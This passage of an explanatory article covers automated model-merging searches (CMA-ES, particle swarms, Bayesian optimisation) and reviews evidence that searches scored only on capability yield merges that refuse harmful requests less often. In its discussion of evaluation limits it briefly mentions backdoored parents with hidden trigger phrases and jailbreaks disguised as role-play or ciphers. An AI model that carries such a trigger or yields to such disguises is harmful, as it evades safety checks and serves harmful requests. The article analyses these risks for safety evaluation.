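# Safety of automatically searched model merges

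## Merged models, their parents and how their safety is measured

A merged language model is made by combining the weights or layers of two or more existing models, called its parents, without training the result. Weights are the numbers, billions of them, that determine how a language model turns input text into output. A parent is an expert if its developer has fine-tuned it for one domain, such as mathematics or medicine, by training it further on a narrower body of text. To make a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese, for example, a developer can compute new weights from those of a Japanese parent and a mathematics expert.

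An ensemble also pools several models, but it runs all of them on every question and combines their predictions. A merge of weights takes no more computation to run than one parent. Song and Zheng (2026) put this point first in their survey of the field, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, gave an early demonstration using CLIP, an image model, which they fine-tuned 72 times under different training settings. They ranked the versions and, starting with the best, added each further one to the average only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, whereas the common practice was to keep only the best version. The average classified 81.0% of test images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the best single version.

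Merging is attractive mostly because it costs less than training. Publishers often release a model's weights but keep its training data private, so outsiders can't retrain one model on everything the parents learned from. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, where they wanted to combine a Japanese model with two mathematics experts. The training data of both experts was private, and the Japanese model derived from one trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, a run they estimated at more than 10,000 GPU-hours. Merging needs only the published weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that can run on a laptop without a GPU because it loads only the pieces of each model that the current step needs. The user writes a short configuration file that names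 the parents, the method and its settings. Skipping the training run also skips safety training, so any tendency the merged model has to refuse harmful requests must come from its parents.

Mixing weights mainly requires that each position in the list of weights do roughly the same job in every parent. Two networks trained from separate random starts arrange their internal features in unrelated orders, so averaging them position by position produces nonsense. Models fine-tuned from the same base model keep the base's arrangement. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. The loss (the training measure of error) halfway between two models exceeds the average of their two losses by at most (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The guarantee weakens with the square of the distance between the parents. It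 also covers only what the loss measures, and a loss computed on mathematics problems does not measure refusals.

### Task vectors

Most merging methods work on the changes that fine-tuning made, and leave the base model's own weights alone. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named these changes the task vector: the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it came from. With τₖ for the task vector of parent k, the basic merge is

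merged = base + Σₖ λₖτₖ

Each coefficient λₖ sets how much of parent k's change goes into the merge. With a single parent, λ = 0 gives the base and λ = 1 gives the parent. A toy case with two parents and three weights shows the arithmetic.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Parent A | 1.40 | 0.52 | −0.50 |
| Parent B | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.70 |
| Task vector of A | +0.40 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
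| Task vector of B | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| Merge with both λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.53 | −0.60 |
| Merge with both λ = 1 | 1.30 | 0.56 | −0.90 |
| TIES merge (explained below) | 1.40 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

When both coefficients are 0.5, the merge is the plain average of A and B. When both are 1, the third weight is −0.90, which is lower than in either parent, so no average of the two could have produced it. Adding the changes can also partly cancel them. A raised the first weight by 0.40 and B lowered it by 0.10, so the merge raises it by only 0.30, although A may depend on the full increase.

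Such interference lowers accuracy modestly. Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors from eight image-classification tasks. Merges of two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

### Averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Linear averaging, the oldest method, combines the weights of two parents, θ₁ and θ₂, as λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1. The parents must have the same architecture and, in practice, a common base model, but no task vectors are needed.

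Averaging gives a point on the straight line between the parents, and that point can be a shorter vector than either parent. For example, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows the arc between the parents, which preserves the length. Goddard and colleagues interpret its success as a sign that the curved path often passes through lower loss than the straight one. SLERP can merge only two parents at a time.

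TIES is a three-step method for reducing interference. The first step, trimming, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and resets the rest to zero. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found that they could keep just the largest 20% and lose almost no performance on the task. The second step elects a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving changes and taking the sign of the total. The third averages only the changes that agree with that sign. The user then scales the result by λ and adds it to the base. In the toy case, suppose that trimming keeps the two largest changes of each parent. The second weight returns to its base value. On the first weight, A's +0.40 outweighs B's −0.10, so only A's change is used. On the third, the parents agree and their changes average to −0.30. Sign conflicts can remain after trimming even with two parents, and Yadav and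 colleagues found that they become more common as the number of parents grows.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DARE, which randomly sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, a change of −0.40 becomes −4.0 one time in ten and zero the other nine times, so its average is still −0.40. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum over many inputs, so its expected value is also unchanged. The proof covers only the expected value, but experiments found that individual random draws also work. Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the changes, and up to 99% in large models, with little effect on performance. The method depends on the changes being small, typically within 0.002. After long further pre-training, the changes reach about 0.03 and DARE fails, which is a problem for parents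 adapted to a new language. DARE does not merge models itself, so users apply it to each task vector and then either add the results or combine them with TIES, which is called DARE-TIES.

Layer stacking, which MergeKit's users call "frankenmerging", leaves the weights as they are and assembles whole layers from several parents into a new model.

### What "safety" means in this literature

Papers on merging mostly use "safety" to mean refusing harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to evaluate the alignment of merged models. Their paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, defines alignment broadly, as responses that are safe, ethical and consistent with human values, but measures only whether a model answers unsafe prompts safely. The model answers 1,733 such prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers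 that annotators have labelled for harmlessness. Llama Guard 2, a language model built to classify text by safety risk, then marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the alignment score is the percentage marked safe.

Parent models' safety scores vary widely. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant with safety training, scored 97.9, which means it gave unsafe answers to about 36 of the prompts. OpenBioLLM, a biomedical expert of the same size, scored 48.3, or roughly 900 unsafe answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 91.5, the mathematics expert WizardMath 80.0, and MAmmoTH, an expert in science and mathematics, 64.8. In both of the two-parent merges that Hammoud and colleagues tried, the parent with the domain knowledge refused less. If the prompts are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 1.3 points for a score near 91 and 2.4 points for one near 48, so a difference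 of about one point is little evidence that one model is safer than another.

Because every prompt is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a safety score of 100, and so might one too damaged to write a coherent answer. Hammoud and colleagues equate "marked safe" with "refused", but the classifier only checks for harmful content, so it can also mark evasive or garbled replies as safe. The safety score therefore needs to be read alongside a capability score. Even together, the two scores would not detect excessive refusal, such as refusing to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug, unless the tests also include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

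A set of plainly worded requests also does not test resistance to adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, in which a user hides the same request in a role-play or a cipher. A model can refuse the plain version and answer the disguised one. The test does not measure honesty either, so a medical merge that invents a drug interaction loses no points. A developer can also train a parent to act normally until a particular phrase appears, and this hidden behaviour will not affect the score unless the prompts include that phrase. Finally, the test covers only written replies to single questions, which give little idea of what a model would do as an agent with access to files or a payment system and many steps to take on its own.

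Hammoud and colleagues warn that users of their method might wrongly assume the resulting models are perfectly safe. A high alignment score is good evidence that a model refuses openly harmful requests like those in BeaverTails, as judged by Llama Guard, but weak evidence about anything else.

### Why the recipe matters

The merge recipe is the full set of choices that turns given parents into one model: the method, the coefficients, how much of each task vector to keep and, for stacked models, the order of the layers. It can affect the result as much as the choice of parents does. Goddard and colleagues merged the medical model Meditron-7B with Llama2-7B-Chat in four ways. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the merges scored from 41.2 with DARE-TIES to 48.4 with linear averaging, while the parents scored 33.1 and 46.4. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the DARE-TIES merge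 scored 36.4, below Meditron's 38.4. The two simplest methods did best here, but one pair of parents is not enough to rank the methods in general.

Akiba and colleagues' merges of three parent models are a starker example. They were tested on 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, and an answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The best parent scored 30.0. A TIES merge scored 4.4 and a DARE-TIES merge scored 35.2, both with settings from a popular tutorial. An automatic search over DARE-TIES settings found a merge that scored 52.0. The two DARE-TIES merges have the same parents and differ mainly in two settings for each parent, a coefficient and the share of its task vector to keep. The 17-point gap between them is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 6 points with 250 problems.

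Coefficients affect safety in the same way. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic internet comments, and a classifier judged 57% of its output toxic, against 4.8% for the original. When they flipped the sign of the coefficient, subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model instead of adding it, the figure fell to 0.8%. In a merge of Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH by the basic formula, with Mistral as the base, λ = 0 gives Mistral, with an alignment score of 91.5, and λ = 1 gives MAmmoTH, with 64.8. Choosing a value in between therefore also sets the merged model's level of refusal, even if no one measures it.

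For a long time people picked such values by intuition, and Akiba and colleagues described merging as "a form of black art or alchemy". Testing every combination is impractical, since six settings with ten possible values each make a million recipes, and each recipe produces a different model to test. But a candidate merge needs no training before it is tested, so a computer can build and score hundreds of them. Akiba and colleagues therefore used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, to choose the values, optimizing only for accuracy on 1,069 Japanese mathematics problems.

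## How a search chooses the mixture of weights

Akiba and colleagues ran a weight-mixing search, which looks for how much each parent's weights should contribute to the merge. Researchers call this merging in "parameter space". Their search had two settings for each of three parents, so each recipe is a list of six numbers.

The search builds a merge, tests it and records its score, called its fitness. It uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) to choose which recipes to try next. Ordinary training, which calculates the direction to adjust each number to reduce the error, doesn't work well here because the score is a count of correct answers, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged.

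### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws its recipes at random from a multivariate normal distribution, which can be pictured as a cloud of points that is densest in the middle. The mean m is the centre of the cloud and the current best guess. The step size σ sets how widely the cloud spreads. The covariance matrix C sets its shape, meaning which settings vary most and which tend to rise and fall together. Each candidate recipe is

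x = m + σz, with z drawn from N(0, C)

Akiba and colleagues started every setting at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/6, so about two thirds of the first draws for any one setting fell between 0.33 and 0.67.

Each generation begins with a batch of such draws. The default batch size for n settings is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which gives nine recipes for six settings. The computer merges the parents according to each recipe, runs the nine resulting models on the test problems and ranks them by fitness. The mean then moves to a weighted average of the best four recipes, with weights of about 0.49, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.07 in the standard version of the algorithm.

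Here is an invented example with only two settings, the coefficients of parents A and B, and a starting mean of (0.50, 0.50).

| Rank | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Accuracy | Weight in the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 41% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 36% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.07 |
| New mean | 0.65 | 0.59 | | |

Next, the algorithm stretches the cloud in the direction that raises both coefficients, as the two best recipes did. The next batch will therefore contain more recipes in which A and B rise together. The stretching is meant to make good solutions more probable, as Khalifa, Tan and colleagues explain in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024). The algorithm also adjusts the step size, σ, which grows if the mean keeps moving the same way from one generation to the next and shrinks if successive moves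 cancel out.

Fitness affects the search only through the ranking of recipes. The top recipe gets the same weight whether its model solved one more problem than the runner-up's or a hundred more. The algorithm also treats two recipes with equal accuracy the same, even if one of the resulting models refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the other complies.

### The Japanese mathematics merge

Akiba and colleagues merged three parent models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma for Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel for mathematics. They ran 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations of nine. In each trial they built a model and had it answer 1,069 problems, for a total of over a million answers. The problems were Japanese translations from the test portion of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They avoided the training portion, the more natural choice, because the mathematics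 parents had already trained on it and early attempts to use it gave inaccurate scores. A program took the last number in each output as the answer, and a language classifier checked that the reasoning was in Japanese.

After the trials, the researchers kept the recipe with the highest accuracy on the search problems. That accuracy overstates how good the model is, because the highest of 1,000 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Accuracy on the 250 test problems, which were not used in the search, is a fairer measure.

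On those 250 problems, the searched merge scored 52.0 and its best parent, Abel, scored 30.0. The other two parents, WizardMath and Shisa Gamma, scored 18.4 and 9.6. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems used in the search, and the best of those models scored 43.2. The merge's lead of about nine points over that model is about the smallest that would be reliable on a test of 250 problems.

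The mathematics parents scored low partly because they had to read the questions and write their reasoning in Japanese. One of them, WizardMath, solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English. The Japanese parent could supply the missing language ability, so the result is less mysterious than the parents' low scores make it look.

The search also changed abilities that it never scored. The merge averaged 70.5 on nine general Japanese tests, compared with 66.1 for Shisa Gamma. But on the test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 65.7, below Shisa Gamma's 72.1. The search did not score refusals either, and Akiba and colleagues state that their study does not cover alignment. This was a capability-only search, meaning that its fitness measured task performance but not safety.

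The winning recipe kept a much larger share of the Japanese parent's task vector than of the others. This fits DARE's weakness on models that have gone through long pre-training, as the Japanese parent had. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but found no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data.

### Recipes outside the range of averages

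The three evolved coefficients were similar to one another and summed to nearly 2, so each was around two thirds. In an average they would sum to 1. The basic merging formula can be rearranged to show what the extra does:

merged = (1 − Σₖ λₖ) × base + Σₖ λₖθₖ

where θₖ stands for the weights of parent k. When the coefficients sum to 1, the base drops out and the merge is a mixture of the parents. When they sum to 2, the base enters with a coefficient of −1. A weight that fine-tuning raised by 0.3 in all three parents then goes up by 0.6, an overshoot like the one in the earlier toy case. (DARE and TIES discard some changes, so the formula is only approximate for this merge.)

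Akiba and colleagues concluded that amplifying the parents' contributions had worked better than interpolating between them, but one of their later experiments makes this less certain. They repeated the search on the same three parents with normalized weights, which usually means dividing the coefficients by their total, and the resulting merge scored 50.0. The two-point difference from the original merge is well within the margin of error. The average on general Japanese tests dropped from 70.5 to 65.9, but with one search of each kind it is hard to know why.

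Later methods can search a wider range of mixtures. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, classify methods by the geometry of their combinations. A convex combination is an ordinary weighted average, whose coefficients are never negative and sum to 1. An affine combination also has coefficients that sum to 1, but some can be negative. They show that Model Swarms, an earlier method in which a group of models moves through the space of weights, makes affine combinations, because each model moves away from the worst model found so far as well as towards the best. They class Akiba and colleagues' search as convex, which is wrong for the published recipe because its coefficients sum to nearly 2.

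Their own method, MERGEvolve, can produce models that are not mixtures of the parents. It starts from a merge, and in each of ten rounds it tests ten copies with random noise added to their weights, then shifts the model towards the noise that scored well. Even the starting merge may subtract some parents. The proof that it is an average assumes that the mixing weights are non-negative and sum to 1, but the formula given for the experiments subtracts the same amount from every mixing weight so that they sum to zero, which makes the mixing weights of the lowest-ranked experts negative.

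*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows subtraction, with each coefficient between −1 and 1. The best merges from each round become the parents for the next, so an expert's total coefficient can fall outside that range. If two merges each contain an expert at full strength and the next round adds both at full strength, that expert has a coefficient of 2.

Weights outside the range between the parents matter for safety because the parents' scores are a weaker guide to the resulting merge. A developer who stays on the line between two parents can measure both ends, a reference that is missing past them, although a merge on the line may still not score between its parents. Ilharco and colleagues made a model less toxic by subtracting a toxic task vector, and subtraction can remove good behaviour in the same way. If subtracting a parent that had learned to refuse harmful requests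 let the merge solve one more problem, a search that scores only capability would select that merge.

### Tools and later algorithms

Anyone can now run such a search with free software. The user picks the parent models and the tests, and the software searches for the mixture of weights. After Akiba and colleagues published their method, developers added it to Optuna Hub, a collection of optimization programs, and to MergeKit, where the command is called mergekit-evolve. Song and Zheng also list Mergenetic, a library meant to make evolutionary merging accessible to practitioners.

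Scoring takes most of the computation, because every candidate has to be run on the whole test set. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as the reason evolutionary merging had been impractical on home computers, and presents MERGE³, a method that estimates fitness from less testing. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a merge's score from its settings alone, so that developers can compare search algorithms with little computation. Full scoring is still practical for a company or university. Jiang and colleagues ran eight searches on a model with 8 billion weights, testing 160 candidates in each, in about six and a half hours altogether.

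The method also works on far larger models. Khalifa and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Cohere, used CMA-ES to combine 16 versions of a model with 104 billion weights. These versions were by-products of development that a company would normally discard. Half came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and half from preference optimization, which trains it towards the answers people prefer. The first half tended to write better code, and the second half followed instructions better. The researchers tried only 50 sets of coefficients, each required to sum to 1. For each pair of skills they tested, the search found a better balance than any single version had, and it beat simpler ways of averaging by up to 2.2 points. The best merges used nearly all 16 versions. Models often learn to refuse during preference optimization, so a search like this also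 determines how much of that training survives, and this one chose the mixture by test scores for skills such as coding.

Most of the newer algorithms try to find a good recipe in fewer trials. Zhang, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *PSO-Merging*, replaced CMA-ES with a particle swarm. Each particle is a complete model, and the starting swarm consists of the base, the experts and a thinned copy of each expert made with DARE. At every step, a particle moves by

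v = 0.2 × (previous v) + 2r₁ × (best model so far − current model) + 2r₂ × (this particle's own best − current model)

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. On the first move there is no previous v, and each particle's own best is where it already stands, so it simply heads for the best model in the swarm. It can travel up to twice the distance. Half the time it overshoots, and its own starting model then has a negative coefficient in the result.

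The swarm averaged 56.8 across tests of instruction following, code and mathematics when merging three experts based on Llama-2-13B, compared with 50.2 for CMA-ES. This is weak evidence against CMA-ES because it had only about 15 trials, or two generations, whereas Akiba and colleagues had used 1,000. The comparison was also meant to give both methods the same number of trials, but by the paper's description, a swarm of seven models that moves five times needs about 35 trials.

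EvoGM uses small neural networks to propose the coefficients. It records every recipe tried and labels the top 30% winners and the rest losers. One network learns to turn a losing recipe into something close to the average winner. A second network learns the reverse, and a penalty applies if a recipe passed through both does not return roughly to its original form. The penalty keeps the first network from producing the same recipe every time. When merging ten small experts for eight tasks at once, EvoGM averaged 0.380 and CMA-ES 0.375, so the added networks improved the result very little. EvoGM did better when Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiments with four random seeds, averaging 0.421 against 0.402 for PSO-Merging.

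Sakana AI, where Akiba and colleagues worked, has since moved towards populations of models that compete and are merged with each other. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes one such method, called M2N2. In earlier searches the user decides in advance which blocks of weights share a coefficient, whereas M2N2 lets the boundaries between blocks evolve. It also changes the search's goal to keep the population diverse, because merging two models with different strengths is more useful than merging two near copies. Sakana AI compares this to organisms that compete for survival and choose mates.

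A separate group's paper, *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), builds on M2N2 by rewarding sparsity, meaning that many of a model's weights are zero. Its program repeatedly prunes small weights and merges pairs of models, so one parent's values can fill the gaps left in the other. The better-scoring parent contributes more to each layer, but the coefficients stay between 0 and 1. A merge of a mathematics expert and a multilingual expert solved 79.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.0% for a particle swarm and 74.2% for a plain average. On multilingual questions, the plain average scored slightly higher than both, with 18.5% against 17.0% and 16.4%.

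Bayesian optimization is the main alternative to evolution. The computer tests a handful of recipes and fits a statistical model to the results. For any untested recipe, this model predicts a score and how uncertain that score is. The computer then builds and tests the merge with the largest expected improvement, updates the predictions and repeats. A recipe can be worth testing because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. According to Song and Zheng, this approach needs far fewer trials than evolution to find merges of similar quality, especially if the search covers only coefficients.

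Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, applied Bayesian optimization to several skills at once. Their search returns a Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It did better than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, with about 100 trials for each method. The advantage was small when there was only one coefficient to choose, so random guessing is probably good enough for a simple average of two models.

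### What the searches count as success

The table lists what each search was free to do with the parents and what it scored.

| Source | Method | Coefficients | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | CMA-ES | Total not fixed, reached nearly 2 | Mathematics problems answered in Japanese |
| Khalifa and colleagues | CMA-ES | Not negative, total of 1 | Average over skills such as code, instruction following and reasoning |
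| Zhang and colleagues | PSO-Merging | Can be negative | Average over language tasks, or over instruction following, code and mathematics, with science questions added in one experiment |
| Jiang and colleagues | EvoGM | −1 to 1 in each round | Accuracy on language tasks, or on knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and abstention |
| Wang and colleagues | MERGEvolve | Not limited to mixtures of parents | Tasks including reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, code and translation |
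| Zhang and colleagues | Sparsity-aware evolution | 0 to 1 in each layer | Mathematics and multilingual knowledge, plus sparsity |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Bayesian optimization | Total of 1 for linear merges | Instruction following, mathematics and, with three parents, code, each scored separately |

None of these seven fitness functions includes a harmful request. M2N2's stated goal is a sum or average of task scores, adjusted for diversity, and it also measures safety only if the user chooses a task that measures it. The prompts in the instruction-following tests are the most like what a user might type, but these tests count compliance as success. Sparsity-aware evolution shows that a fitness function can include something other than task performance, and adding such a term requires few changes to the search.

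EvoGM comes closest to an exception, because Jiang and colleagues label two of their eight datasets "safety-related". One is TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The other is AbstainQA, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Both test forms of honesty, which most searches don't measure. But a model could do well on both and still give clear, accurate instructions for a crime.

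Including a test in the fitness did not guarantee a better score on it either. When Jiang and colleagues searched for one model to handle all eight tasks, the selected model scored 39.7% on TruthfulQA, while the base model had scored 42.5%. With 617 test questions, the drop could be due to chance. A search that maximizes an average can also select a model that does worse on one task, because gains on other tasks can make up for the loss.

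## What happens to refusals when only capability is scored

Akiba and colleagues warn that their models may get facts wrong because their study leaves out alignment, but they don't mention harmful requests. They add that a merge inherits its parents' limitations and that some of their merges gave incoherent answers. They also say that combining diverse models could lead to unexpected behaviour or biases, and they recommend further checks before anyone uses such models in critical settings or offers them to the public.

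Two of the models are public. Sakana AI's *EvoLLM-JP-v1-7B* is the Japanese mathematics merge, and its *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B* replaces WizardMath with a parent that has a more permissive licence. Both download pages describe the model as an experimental research prototype and give no safety results. The sample code on both pages starts with an instruction in Japanese that describes the model as a helpful, unbiased and uncensored assistant. Anyone testing either model's refusals would need to test with and without that instruction.

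Independent safety tests of these two models are hard to find. In *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) had people grade how 12 models used in Japan answered 183 sensitive questions, but neither EvoLLM-JP model was included. The results varied greatly even though these were plain questions with no jailbreaks, so we can't assume that a Japanese model refuses well. A test would be easy to run, because Suzuki and colleagues have released their questions and Weights & Biases has published the evaluation scripts for its *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3*, which ranks models on Japanese tasks including toxicity and bias.

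One parent, WizardMath, has a published alignment score, but that score was measured on English prompts and is weak evidence about a merge that has two other parents and answers in Japanese.

### Evolutionary search against grid search

Hammoud and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran evolutionary searches with and without safety in the fitness function. The capability-only searches, which left safety out, used three pools of parent models: Mistral-7B-Instruct and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics expert; LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical expert; and Mistral-7B-Instruct, MAmmoTH and WizardMath.

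CMA-ES optimized the coefficients and the merging method's other settings, such as the share of each task vector to keep, over 100 steps. For comparison, Hammoud and colleagues ran a grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values. For two-parent merges with TIES and DARE-TIES, they tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for both the weight and the share to keep. For SLERP, they tried ten positions along the arc. From each grid, they reported the merge with the best accuracy on the domain tests.

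Hammoud and colleagues then scored every final merge on the same 1,733 BeaverTails prompts as the parents. The accuracy tests used multiple-choice or two-option questions. They covered science and mathematics for the first pool, and biology and medicine for the second. The third pool was tested on ARC (science reasoning) and WinoGrande (common sense), and the table lists the results in that order.

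| Parents | Method | Alignment, grid | Alignment, evolution | Accuracy, grid | Accuracy, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
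| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 59.2 / 74.8 | 56.2 / 73.2 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 / 74.6 | 57.0 / 74.0 |

The evolved merge was less safe in seven of the eight comparisons. In the biomedical pool with TIES, it gave about 350 unsafe answers, compared with 185 for the grid-search merge and 36 for LLaMA. The largest drop came with three parents, where the evolved TIES merge answered more than half of the harmful prompts unsafely. The parents in that pool had scored 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0. The exception was SLERP in the biomedical pool, where the evolved merge scored 3.7 points higher on safety than the grid-search merge.

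The low scores are probably not the result of damaged models. Llama Guard can mark garbled replies as safe, so a damaged model could still score well. The merge with an alignment score of 49.1 also answered 56.2% of the ARC questions correctly, more than either Mistral or WizardMath.

### What the fitness rewarded

The accuracy results don't support the idea that the search gave up refusals to gain capability. In the eight comparisons, seven evolved merges were both less safe and less accurate, and the other was safer and slightly more accurate. Some of the accuracy differences are only a fraction of a point, but trading refusals for capability should have produced at least one clear gain in accuracy.

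The explanation probably starts with how the search measured fitness. Hammoud and colleagues had each expert write and answer questions about its own field. The search then scored each candidate merge by its cross-entropy loss on those answers, not by its accuracy on these tests. The loss depends on how much probability the merge gives to each successive token of the expert's text. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 0.5 adds 0.69. A merge can therefore improve its fitness by matching the expert's wording more closely, without getting any more questions right.

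A copy of the expert would do very well on such a score. The expert generated each answer by choosing its most probable token at every step, so it assigns its own answers high probability. In both two-parent pools, the expert also refused less than the other parent. The search may therefore have pulled the merge towards the expert's general behaviour, including its tendency to answer harmful requests. This is a guess, since Hammoud and colleagues do not report the winning coefficients.

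In the one relevant experiment, which used the biomedical pool with TIES, they replaced the expert's questions with 1,000 from the validation portions of existing medical and biology tests, none of which they used in the final evaluation. The evolved merge's alignment score rose from 79.8 to 89.7 and its accuracy from 73.2 to 73.8, close to grid search's 89.3 and 74.1.

Both runs used the same algorithm, parents and merging method, so the ten-point loss depended on the questions used to measure fitness and cannot be a general effect of evolutionary search. The models in the pool still wrote the reference answers to the real questions, which complicates the guess about imitation. Perhaps test questions draw out short answers with less of the expert's style to copy, but the experiment can't show that. Hammoud and colleagues didn't report a run with real questions for the other two pools, so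 nobody knows whether the score of 49.1 would have recovered too.

A third method in the same experiments, LM-Cocktail, used the expert-written questions without any search. It measures each parent's loss on the reference answers and converts the losses into positive mixing weights that sum to 1. Its merges scored 72.5, 92.6 and 62.3 in the three pools, 11 to 13 points higher than the evolved TIES merges. Expert-written questions therefore don't always produce results as poor as the TIES searches did.

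LM-Cocktail also differs from TIES in that it can only produce averages of the parents. SLERP likewise stays between its two parents, and in both two-parent pools the evolved SLERP merge was safer than the evolved TIES and DARE-TIES merges. This fits the earlier concern about recipes outside the range of the parents. Checking whether leaving that range caused the difference would require the coefficients or a TIES search restricted to averages.

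### Weaknesses of the comparison

Grid search was also a capability-only search, with fewer candidates. Hammoud and colleagues picked the most accurate merge from each grid and had no rule against unsafe ones. The table therefore compares two kinds of selection and includes no unselected merges. The grid also had an advantage in accuracy, because the researchers appear to have chosen its winner by the same test scores they reported. This may explain some of the evolved merges' shortfall in accuracy.

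Whether a merge appears to have lost safety depends on the baseline. The grid-search TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored 5.5 points below its parents' average alignment score of 78.2. The less safe evolved merge of LLaMA and OpenBioLLM scored 79.8, which is 6.7 points above its parents' average of 73.1. Someone adding medical knowledge to LLaMA would lose 18 points with that merge, while someone starting with OpenBioLLM would gain more than 30. The best baseline for measuring the effect of selection would be the average safety of all the candidates the search built, but Hammoud and colleagues evaluated safety only for the merges they reported.

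Merging can also reduce refusals without any search. Hammoud and colleagues tested a public merge of seven Mistral-based models, made with DARE, that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. They don't mention any search being used to make it. The merge scored 53.0, while its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, with an average of 77.5. Merging itself could also cause some of the loss in the searched merges, whatever fitness function the search used.

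Every pool in the search experiments also contained a parent with weak refusals, so the experiments can't show what a capability-only search does when all the parents refuse reliably. The 27-point drop is therefore not a forecast for a developer who merges several well-aligned assistants.

Sampling error in the test is a smaller problem. The margin of error is around three points for most of the gaps in the table. The drops of 9 to 27 points are far outside it, but the SLERP changes of −3.2 and +3.7 are only just outside, so neither is a sound basis for a theory. The measurement also seems stable, since Mistral scores 91.5, 91.6 and 91.9 in three of the paper's tables, a spread of about seven prompts.

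Chance in the search is harder to rule out. A second run of CMA-ES can produce a different merge, and Hammoud and colleagues report one result for each setting. The eight rows of the table are also not independent repetitions. TIES and DARE-TIES differ only in how they thin out the task vectors, and if both keep every change they are the same method. Their grid searches in the biomedical pool have identical alignment and accuracy scores, which suggests that both produced the same merge.

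A stronger test would run each search several times from different random starts and score every candidate for safety without letting that score influence the search. It would also include a pool of parent models that all reliably refuse harmful requests. Comparing the safety and capability scores would show whether more capable candidates tended to be less safe, which determines how selecting for capability affects safety.

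### Price's equation

George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that makes this exact. It gives the change in the average of any trait when some members of a population contribute more to the next generation than others, even if the trait has no influence on which members are selected. For a merge search, the population is a batch of candidate recipes and the trait is the safety score S of the model each recipe produces.

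Let w be the weight that the search gives a recipe when it selects: 1 if it keeps the recipe and 0 if it discards it, or something in between. (Biologists call w fitness, but here fitness already means the score used for ranking.) The average safety of the selected recipes is the total of w × S divided by the total of w, which equals mean(wS)/mean(w). By the definition of covariance,

mean(wS) = Cov(w, S) + mean(w) × mean(S)

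Dividing by mean(w) and subtracting the original average, mean(S), leaves the change caused by selection:

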